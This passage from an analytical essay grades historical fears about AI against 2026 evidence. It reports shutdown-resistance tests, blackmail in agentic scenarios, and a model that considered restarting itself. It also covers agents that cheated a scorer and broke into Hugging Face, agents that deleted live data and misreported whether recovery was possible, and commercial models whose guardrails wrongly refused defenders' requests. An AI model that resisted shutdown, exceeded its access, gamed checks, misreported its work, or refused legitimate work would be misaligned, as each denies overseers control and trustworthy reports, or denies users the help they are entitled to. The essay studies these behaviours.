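Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested a much more ordinary situation, in which a shutdown would stop a model before it had finished a simple task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, several of which sometimes sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish the task.

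According to ScienceAlert, 8 of the 13 models Palisade tested interfered with a shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials when they had no instructions about how to respond to it. When Palisade told them to allow it, 6 still interfered. But the models' behaviour varied more than these counts suggest. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), gives rates for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Without instructions, they resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Palisade told Grok 4 that shutting down took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2%.

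Schlatter and colleagues found rates of interference with shutdown as high as 97%, despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. To their surprise, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and should carry more weight than a user's message. This may be why the highest rate is so far above 72%.

A team at Google DeepMind then tried to find the motive. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports three results that match the predictions for a machine protecting a task.

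- When the instructions made clear that shutting down came before the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs.
- When the team added that a newer model would replace them and that they would be wiped, all three still complied every time.
- When the shutdown came after the task was finished, all three complied every time, even without the clearer instructions.

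The team concluded that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions and that the tests gave little evidence of a survival drive. It did not rule out a mild preference for survival, which the tests were too noisy to measure. The title of Palisade's paper also points to incomplete tasks as the cause.

At least one newer model still resists shutdown. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, audited the flagship model of the Chinese company DeepSeek. In tests without added guardrails, the model tampered with its shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases. The researchers stressed that this happened in scripted tests, not in live use. DeepSeek paid for the audit, but Concordia says that the fee did not depend on the results and that DeepSeek had no veto over them.

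*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that researchers found models would also use deception to prevent the shutdown of another AI model, which fear of their own death can't explain.

### The objections

Critics have objected most strongly to the blackmail study and others like it. They argue that the researchers steered the models, that the models were continuing a familiar story, and that the results can be explained without a will to live.

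Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that researchers steer models into resisting shutdown. It cites a lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, described a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid replacement and said, "This thing really doesn't want to be shut down." The essay compares his account with transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo's researchers had told the model to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that "nothing else matters", and had given it an email that explained how it could copy itself. When Quanta asked Hinton about this, he said his source was a paragraph in Anthropic's safety document for Claude 4, so he may have had a different experiment in mind.

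The complaint about steering is fair for Apollo's experiment but applies less well to Anthropic's. Salib points out that Anthropic's researchers never told the models how much weight to give the goal, and in some versions gave them no goal at all. But the researchers did remove the peaceful options. Many models would surely have tried persuasion first if the emails had not shown that it had already failed. The 96% figure is the rate in a situation that the researchers had narrowed to giving in or doing harm, so it doesn't measure the chance that an office assistant will blackmail its manager.

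In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that language models are very good at continuing a narrative, and that every detail of the blackmail scenario pointed towards blackmail. In the scenario, sympathetic colleagues mourned the model in advance, and one wrote of "losing our Alex in just a few hours". Given such details, Boudry would have been surprised if the model had not written something that read like a desperate attempt to save its own life. He quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who argues that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it would write romance in a romance novel.

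Boudry also argues that no will to live is involved. Like Zador and LeCun on the urge to dominate, he traces the drive to survive to natural selection, which AI has not gone through. His example is a chess program, which in a loose sense wants to win but never resists when someone switches it off just before checkmate. Its goal covers only the current game. He thinks developers should give more advanced systems similarly limited goals, which apply only while the system is running and always give way to further instructions.

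The chess example responds to Omohundro, who had used a chess robot to argue the opposite, but a chess program has no information about its plug. The models in Anthropic's study were much closer to the robot Omohundro had in mind, because they could read an email about their replacement and reply to it. Limiting a system's goals is sensible, but an instruction to allow shutdown is such a limit, and Grok 4 often did not follow it.

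Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta that people don't behave as Omohundro's argument predicts. Someone you ask for a cup of coffee does not start gathering the world's resources so that nobody can stop them. Thorstad makes a similar point more formally, arguing that to predict resistance you have to know all of an agent's goals and how it weighs them, since resisting could set some of them back.

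Mitchell's argument is a good reply to the claim that any intelligent system will resist being switched off, but it does less to show that actual systems won't. A person fetching coffee has manners, other plans and a fear of the police, and only tests can settle whether a given AI model has an equivalent. In Palisade's tests, GPT-5 allowed the shutdown when told to, but Grok 4 did not.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Quanta Magazine also interviewed, goes further. He thinks a system can care about surviving only if it has something like a living body, which falls apart unless it constantly maintains itself. A chatbot's words don't affect whether it continues to exist, so it has nothing at stake. If Di Paolo is right, today's models can't feel the fear HAL describes when it says "I'm afraid." They can still act to protect a task, as HAL says it is doing with the mission, because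 that doesn't require caring about anything in Di Paolo's sense.

Thorstad mainly objects to the inference from these tests to catastrophe. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will. But he argues that the tasks in Palisade's tests could not have hurt anyone, so they reveal little about whether a model would resist when its actions were about to cause a disaster. He adds that this was one study of one kind of task, that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and that clearer instructions reduced it. The DeepSeek audit, published five months later, weakens his point about Grok 4, but his other points still hold.

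### Whether the reason matters

Two of the critics concede that the behaviour could still be dangerous. Mitchell told Quanta that if people let these systems loose with access to their bank accounts, "even if they're just role-playing, it could still have catastrophic effects". Boudry writes in his Human Progress essay that a model's ability to slip into a role equivalent to deception is reason enough to deny today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts. They are right, because a blackmail letter does the same damage whether a model writes it out of fear of death, to finish a job or as role-play.

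Knowing why a model resists being switched off helps developers predict when it will happen and work out how to stop it. If the cause is conflicting instructions, clearer instructions should fix it. If the model is acting out a story, the resistance should appear mainly in dramatic situations, and developers might be able to stop it by changing the role the model plays. A real survival drive would be the worst case, because it would operate in ordinary situations too and give the model a reason to hide it.

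The evidence that the models were role-playing is mixed. When Anthropic's researchers asked models to consider whether they were in a test, the models misbehaved less when they suspected they were. If they had knowingly been playing along with fiction, recognising it should not have improved their behaviour. But a model might continue a story without recognising it as fiction, or behave better because it suspects that someone is watching.

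Google DeepMind's results tend to support the opposite view. In one version of the test, the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it should allow a shutdown. In 89% of the runs where it still didn't comply immediately, the model considered in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. One can't tell how much this thought contributed without knowing how often it also appeared in runs where the model complied.

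Readers of Google DeepMind's post disagreed about what the clearer instructions had shown. One objected that a model can have a reason to avoid shutdown but give more weight to its instructions. No prompt can list every convenient thing a capable system should not do, and longer training on long tasks may strengthen reasons to avoid shutdown. The reply was that a narrow motive, avoiding an interruption to the particular task, explained everything the team had seen, and that this motive was distinct from a general tendency toward self-preservation.

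The narrow motive is the one in Omohundro's argument, so it is enough for judging whether the old fear held up. The difference between that motive and a general tendency still matters for forecasting, because a general tendency would appear in situations that nobody had thought to write instructions for.

### Whether the stories taught the machines

If models resist shutdown because they continue familiar stories, the people who wrote those stories may have helped cause what they warned of. Anthropic came to suspect this of its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail: safety training might have rewarded it by accident, other training might have spilled over into it, or safety training might have left a gap. They settled mainly on the gap, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations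 and none of it had the model acting as an agent. They thought that in a situation the training had not covered, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and followed its learned expectations of how an AI in such a story behaves. Those expectations "most likely" came from science fiction.

In a test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests that safety training had taught the model to associate good behaviour with a character called Claude, and that under another name it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in general.

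The public claim was stronger. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributed the behaviour primarily to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues did not show this directly, because they never trained a model without such text. They added stories about good AIs and found that behaviour improved. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the added stories could improve behaviour even if something else had caused the problem.

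Researchers also tried to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave. They measured the results with three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time at the start, and 15% after training on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the model behaved well. When the examples also explained why the model was declining to misbehave, the rate fell to about 3%.

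They then tried training examples that were less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on scenes like the test, with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the advice was crucial. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

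In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fiction about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The improvement persisted after later reinforcement learning.

How well these fixes worked in new situations depended on the kind of training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations unlike those scenarios, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests. In the experiments, the model trained to give advice also did best on a wider audit of bad behaviour.

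A score of zero on a famous test calls for some caution, because the model may have been trained on text about the test. The training text for the models in the experiments predated the blackmail study, but nobody can assume that of later models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that they can't rule out harmful actions in situations their tests don't cover. They say Anthropic used these methods on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. That presumably includes Mythos 5, which later attacked a real software project in AISI's exercise, apparently to finish a task.

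### An experiment on what models read

Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the more direct test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained small language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile machines such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

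Each model then answered questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The misaligned action usually offered an obvious benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers had produced the artificial documents to match one set of questions, drawn from AI safety articles, and kept back a second set, drawn from textbooks.

| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
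|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI did make the models' choices worse. But adding more examples of bad AI had little effect, and none on the textbook questions, while adding good examples had a very large effect. Further training to make the models helpful and safe reduced the differences without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on text about aligned AI chose it 9% of the time. Oddly, the model trained on extra documents about bad AI ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to more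 bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to train away.

The models were small, far behind the leading ones, and each version was trained only once. They chose between two answers, so picking at random would score 50%. Scores of 45% and 51% may therefore reflect guesswork as much as anything learned from stories like HAL's. The filter also removed news and technical papers, so the results don't isolate the effect of fiction. If training on text about bad AIs does harm, the specialists who wrote about the danger and the journalists who covered them share the blame with Hollywood.

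### Scoring a prediction that helps itself come true

A rumour that a bank is about to fail can cause the failure by making customers withdraw their money. If the person who started the rumour said the bank had made bad loans, and its loans were sound, they were right about the outcome but wrong about the reason. They haven't shown any skill at judging banks, so nobody should rely on their opinion of other banks.

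The same approach works for warnings about AI. The outcome and the stated reason still get separate grades, regardless of what text the machine was trained on. A warning counts as evidence of its author's good judgement only to the extent that the behaviour would have happened without it, unless the author also foresaw that the warning would help cause the behaviour.

The results from Tice and colleagues can be used to estimate that extent. On the article questions, the rate of misaligned choices was 45% with ordinary text and 31% with most discussion of AI removed, so 69% of the rate remained. On the textbook questions, the rates were 40% and 22%, so 55% remained. If the same proportions applied to resisting shutdown, authors would keep roughly half to two-thirds of their credit. Nobody has shown that they do, and random guessing inflates both shares, so this calculation only illustrates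 the method.

People can also prevent a problem because they were warned about it. Anthropic tested its models for blackmail partly because people had worried for decades about machines that resist shutdown, and after finding it, the company trained its later models not to do it. It is fairer to judge the fear by how models behaved before anyone tried to fix the problem than by Opus 4.5's score of zero, which on its own could make the fear look like a false alarm.

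The shutdown tests are harder to attribute to stories than the blackmail is. Films don't usually show a machine that resists being switched off until it has finished its exercises and then accepts it. In the most film-like version of its test, Google DeepMind told models that they would be wiped and replaced, and they all complied as long as the priorities were clear. A model imitating HAL should have resisted. Blackmail over an affair, in an office full of intrigue, is much easier to explain as imitation of fiction. The two behaviours probably have different causes, and the writers who relied on drama should lose more credit than those who relied on an argument about tasks.

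### Grades for the behaviour, the reason and the outcome

The prediction that machines would act to stop people switching them off held up in part. Models from several companies have done so, sometimes against explicit instructions, but only in tests designed to create a conflict over shutdown. On the same evidence, Warwick Collins's claim that an instruction to self-repair would work like self-defence also held up in part. A narrower claim, that machines could behave this way without being programmed to, held up.

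The idea that machines would resist shutdown because they fear death did not hold up for today's systems. Some models write about threats to their existence, but the resistance disappeared when researchers removed the conflict between shutdown and a task or made the priorities clear. The idea that machines would resist in order to protect a task held up in part. It explains the shutdown tests well, but it doesn't explain why models blackmailed Kyle when a successor would have pursued the same goals, unless they really did distrust him. Omohundro deserves most of the credit for this idea, and Arthur C. Clarke deserves some. In Clarke's novel *2001*, HAL turns on the crew because it can't reconcile an order to report information accurately with an order to keep the mission's purpose secret. This is fairly close to what Google DeepMind found, and more specific than anything in the film.

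The best-documented real case is mild. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news service IT之家, describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a conversation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside program to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and requested a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

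Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this was not misalignment but added that a model which considers and prepares for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious. That seems right. The model had found a way around the shutdown, and nothing in the account suggests that a person stopped the model from using it.

No AI system is publicly known to have kept itself running by defeating people who were trying to turn it off, so the fear did not hold up as a claim about the systems of 2026. But Warwick and the film-makers were mostly imagining machines that match or surpass people, and it is too early to judge the fear for those.

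## Machines that lock people out of data and systems

HAL's most famous act in *2001* is leaving Dave Bowman outside the ship. Many popular warnings also ended with people losing access to something they depended on, but they differed about who or what would lock them out.

In some of these scenarios, the machine itself locks people out. The military computer in *WarGames* (1983) keeps running a nuclear war game that is about to become real, and its operators can no longer log in to cancel the game. They are also afraid to unplug the computer, because the missiles will launch if it fails. Kevin Warwick's network that takes over banking and the stock exchange is a less dramatic example.

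In other stories, people use computers to lock out other people. *The Net* (1995) is about a programmer whose enemies erase her identity by altering official records. Criminals had already tried a cruder attack in December 1989, when thousands of people received a floppy disk that offered information about AIDS. After a while, the program on the disk hid their files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama.

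Neither of these involved AI. Joy came closer in 2000, when he warned that new technologies would bring "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals", but he was thinking of engineered organisms and robots. He had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and he thought runaway copying in a network was a nuisance that could at worst disable a machine or take down a service. Criminals now make a great deal of money from both kinds of disruption.

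Depending on a machine can be dangerous even when nobody is locked out. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and rely on a machine for everything, and they die when it breaks down. The terrorist Theodore Kaczynski turned this idea into an argument, which Joy made famous.

### Agents that deleted live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is allowed to change a working system. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission, had panicked when its queries came back empty, and had broken an instruction to wait for human approval.

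The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. Vanlightly notes in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered everything. If he had believed the agent, he would have given up data that still existed. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had fabricated its answer or lacked information about the available recovery options.

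The agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence about the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything it has done. Replit's response is more informative. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones and had improved its rollback system. It was also working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. So the agent had been able to reach live data while helping to write software, and a mistake that should have damaged only a test copy destroyed the original.

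A few days later Vanlightly came across a second case. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, deleted the files of Anurag Gupta, a user who was only trying it out. Gupta said the agent failed to create a new folder, did not check whether it existed, and then moved his files to the missing folder, overwriting them one after another.

These cases became known because the users posted about them, so they don't show how often agents destroy data. People also destroy data by mistake. In January 2017 a tired engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database, and the company permanently lost about six hours of its users' changes. Nobody has published a good comparison of agents and engineers on this. Agents do add one new problem, because the user may then ask the same system that caused the damage whether the data can be recovered.

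### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had been inside its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out from beginning to end. The company did not yet know that the agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills.

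Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace it to the test itself. OpenAI had told tens of thousands of agents to break into practice programs, and each agent had to use one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. Agents with an impossible task began looking for ways to cheat.

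OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. They soon worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they had wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they tried to find out how the scorer worked. Some looked for clues in other people's runs of the same test, stored at Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack.

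Wijk and colleagues think understanding the scorer was a stronger motive for the agents than stealing the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined because they judged that the board's research would be useful, and because they tended to help their "peers". In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. These conclusions rest largely on what the agents wrote, and the investigators could not run new tests on the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

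The intruders obtained only some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. According to Fortune (2026), the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

This was a serious loss of control, but it was nearly the opposite of a lockout. The agents got into systems they should not have entered, and the people who worked there kept their access. With that much access, the agents could perhaps have shut the staff out, but doing so would not have helped them get a passing score.

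Commercial AI models, not the attacker's system, locked out Hugging Face's staff that week. The staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the break-in, and they first tried leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests, because a file of attack commands looks the same whether an attacker or a defender submits it. Hugging Face calls this "guardrail lockout". Its staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, ran it on their own computers, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

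The refusal resembles HAL's in that people in an emergency asked a machine for help and it declined. But this machine was misapplying its developer's rule to a case the developer had not provided for. No popular writer seems to have worried that a machine would lock people out by being too careful about security.

The claim that machines will deliberately keep people from their own data and systems did not hold up for the AI of 2026. Some models have resisted being switched off in tests, but there is no publicly known case of an AI system shutting its owners out and keeping them out. The claim cannot yet be judged for machines that surpass people. A weaker claim, that machines would make people lose access to their data even when told to leave it alone, held up in part. In Lemkin's case, an agent did this in ordinary use and against explicit instructions, but he got the data back, and nothing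 suggests that the agent had any reason to keep it from him.

### Criminals who use AI

The clearest early evidence of AI-assisted extortion came from a threat report that Anthropic published in August 2025. The company said that someone had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The model helped the attacker break in, choose which data to take, and decide how much to demand based on the victims' finances. It also drafted the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

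That criminal threatened to publish the data rather than lock the owners out of it. The same report includes a case closer to the old fear. Another user built ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that only the criminal can restore them, and sold it for $400 to $1,200 a copy. Anthropic judged that this person could not have made the essential parts work without Claude.

Anthropic can see only what happens on its own service, and outsiders cannot check its account. Still, a company has little to gain from inventing crimes committed with its own product. Another report from August 2025 proved less reliable. The security company ESET reported the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock, but researchers at New York University then recognised it as a prototype they had built in their laboratory.

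Official bodies have mostly described the trend rather than individual cases. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more effective up to 2027. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before then, but within 14 months the agents at Hugging Face came close to carrying one out.

A more recent example comes from a November 2026 report by the Republican chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees, the Homeland Security Committee and a committee on the Chinese Communist Party (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks within days of one another in late September and early October. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used a freely available Chinese security-testing tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The chairmen want American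 firms to stop using Chinese models, so they had a reason to pick an alarming case. Extortion usually begins with a breach, but a breach alone does not amount to extortion.

The claim that people would use AI to lock others out, or to extort money from them, held up, judged only by whether it happened and not by how much difference AI made. Ransomware was already a large criminal industry before language models could help with it. In May 2021 one attack halted the main fuel pipeline to the eastern United States for several days, and the pipeline's operator paid more than $4 million. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many later attacks would have failed, or never started, without AI.

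Joy was partly right, since the ransomware seller who apparently could not program is a minor example of the empowered individuals he warned about. But he expected the danger to come from laboratories and dismissed the danger from computer networks.

### Why the human-directed version came true first

News of Lemkin's database came out a month before Anthropic's report, but that was an accident that a rollback reversed, unlike the events in the stories. Deliberate extortion with AI came from people, mainly because a criminal already has a motive, so nobody had to build a machine that wanted money or power. To do the same on its own account, a machine would need an aim that locking people out would serve, and it would have to keep pursuing that aim after its developers had tested it for this kind of behaviour.

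Criminals can also use a model that is good at only part of the work. If it writes good ransom notes but bad malware, they can buy the malware elsewhere. A machine acting alone has to get every step right.

Mediocre AI is already useful for extortion but nearly useless for seizing control from its owners, because an extortionist can fail against most targets, while a takeover has to succeed against particular owners and keep succeeding. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an attack works on only 2% of organisations. A criminal who tries it on 200 of them can expect four victims and has a 98% chance of at least one. A machine that locks out its owners has to hold out against people who have backups and control the electricity. If they have a 20% chance of regaining control on any given day, the machine has a 21% chance of holding out for a week and about a 0.1% chance of holding out for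 30 days. A far more capable machine would have better odds.

Safeguards are also less effective against criminals than against misbehaving models, because a developer can retrain a model it finds misbehaving, while a criminal can choose the model with the weakest protections. The House Homeland Security Committee says anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful downloadable model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

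None of this makes a machine-directed lockout much less likely in the long run. Such a lockout depends on models becoming more reliable over long tasks, which is already happening, and on their acquiring aims that conflict with their owners', which is harder to predict.

### Kaczynski's argument from dependence

Kaczynski was a mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs in a 17-year campaign. In 1995 the Washington Post printed his manifesto against industrial society after he promised to stop if a major newspaper published it. Kurzweil's book quoted the passage on machines and named its author only on the next page. Joy was disturbed to find that he agreed with part of the passage, and he began showing it to friends to see their reactions when they learned who had written it.

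The passage starts from the assumption that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people. Large, organised systems of machines then do all the work, and either the machines make their own decisions or people keep control.

Kaczynski thought it would be impossible to guess how machines would behave if they made all the decisions. He argued that people could get into that position by letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions gave better results. He did not expect people to hand over power voluntarily or machines to seize it. Meanwhile, society would grow more complicated, until the decisions needed to keep it running were too complex for people to make intelligently. The machines would then be in "effective control", and people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

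If people did keep control, he thought, it would belong to "a tiny elite". Everyone else would be superfluous, because the elite would no longer need their labour. The elite might exterminate them if it was ruthless or, if it was kind, look after them and give them hobbies, which he thought would reduce them to domestic animals.

Joy found "some merit in the reasoning" and treated the first part as a case of unintended consequences, like antibiotic resistance caused by doctors' overuse of the drugs. He also noticed how closely the reasoning agreed with that of Moravec, who was looking forward to the robots. When Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Hillis was talking about humans merging with machines, but his answer would not reassure someone worried by Kaczynski's argument,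 in which people become dependent on machines by getting used to gradual change.

The argument reached a wider audience of programmers in July 2001, when the technology site Slashdot ran *A.I. and the Future*, a column prompted by Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* The column quoted the passage, called it unfortunate that its author had expressed himself through murder, and added, "Because he sure has a point." Readers were divided. One thought the process was well under way in aviation, where computers were taking over navigation and would soon handle landings. This reader expected the pilot to stay on as an emergency backup but be able to do little, because the instruments and wing controls also ran through the computer. The reader stressed that none of this required the machines to intend anything.

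Another reader argued that people adapt when systems fail, though life is unpleasant for a while. The reader pointed out that police officers direct cars when traffic lights fail, and that people live in tents and cook on grills after a hurricane. An outage in July 2024 gives this view some support. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time, but most services were back within days.

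The reply works less well against the failure Kaczynski described. People get through a hurricane partly because the rest of the country still has electricity and can send food. He had in mind a failure that affected everyone, in a society that had forgotten how to do the work without machines. The weak point of his argument is the assumption that people would never notice their dependence while they could still reverse it. They might keep some human skills in reserve, as airlines do when they make pilots practise flying by hand, or refuse to automate some decisions. Kaczynski's only reason for thinking everyone would fail to do this is that automating is always the easier choice.

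### Whether anyone can switch AI off

Kevin Warwick, Warwick Collins and Robert Epstein all said in the 1990s that nobody could switch off the internet. Collins's version held up. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and no person or body has authority over all of them. Governments can cut off only their own countries, as Egypt's did for about five days in early 2011. People may still be able to switch off an AI system, because most of the leading ones run in data centres that their owners control.

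On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, and that hundreds of millions of people had been using the model at issue. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that by 1 July the government had relaxed the controls and Fable 5 was available again.

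So a letter was enough to turn off one of the most capable AI systems in the world, and turning it off was nothing like suicide. But this was a mild test, because customers still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. A government that tried to withdraw all of them at once would meet much more resistance. The episode also fits the other half of Kaczynski's passage fairly well, since a few officials, not the machine, locked an enormous number of people out of a system they used.

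Stopping a misbehaving model is harder than withdrawing a product, because somebody has to notice the misbehaviour first. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around the limits on its network access and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan (2026), *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alarm went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alarm.

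In November OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new central system for stopping the company's research models. OpenAI promises that the system will halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that the models will stop if the system itself breaks down. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and it covers neither the products that customers use nor the time taken to decide. In September the alarm was quick but the stopping was slow, so a better switch would help, though not against a model whose misbehaviour nobody had spotted.

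Collins said people would have to agree on the danger and build a switch for the internet. American politicians have begun to do this for AI. One bill would let the secretary of homeland security order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down. A rival bill would leave the switch with the companies. California's governor has told officials to work towards a kill switch and to check regularly that it works. Experts cited by Stan doubt that a switch would be enough, since large models run in many data centres designed to keep going when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of those centres.

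No central switch can turn off a model that anyone can download. The owner of a copy can delete it or turn off the computer it runs on, but nobody can find every copy. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Its investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, all of which had adopted Chinese models.

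How long removal would take is less clear than the coverage suggests. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that it would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, the chairmen use those figures for foreign technology embedded in American networks, with equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei as the leading example. They expect the same pattern in AI, but they estimate that replacing the models themselves "can take months of work". That would be expensive for a company, but removing the models would be far from suicide for a society.

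If nobody can recall a model, nobody can take it away from the people who use it. Hugging Face could investigate its break-in because it had GLM-5.2 on its own machines when the commercial models refused its requests. GLM-5.2 comes from Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies the chairmen warn about.

The inquiry into that break-in also contains the closest parallel so far to the later stage of Kaczynski's argument. Wijk and colleagues could not have read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, in the time they had without AI. They gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that took them some time to catch. They admit that they had to defer to it substantially, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

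Kaczynski expected people to defer to machines because machines would make better decisions. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have made fewer mistakes than their agents, but deferred to them because the agents were faster. Speed may turn out to be the more common reason to defer.

Kaczynski's full claim, that people will be unable to turn the machines off without destroying themselves, cannot be tested yet, because he made it conditional on machines that do everything better than people. His prediction that people would drift towards that dependence has held up in part. People do hand over judgements they cannot properly check, sometimes to systems they have good reason to distrust, but in 2026 they could still take most of those judgements back if they were willing to wait.

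## Job losses, weapons, and the dangers popular accounts left out

Kaczynski thought an elite would have no use for most people once machines did all the work. Marshall Brain, who founded the website HowStuffWorks, had a similar fear, but he imagined a peaceful change and predicted when it would happen. He begins *Robotic Nation* with a trip to McDonald's, where his children ordered on a touch screen, and goes on to predict that more than half the US workforce would be unemployed. The essay was circulating by July 2003, when Slashdot's *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003) asked readers whether he was right.

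### Marshall Brain's timetable

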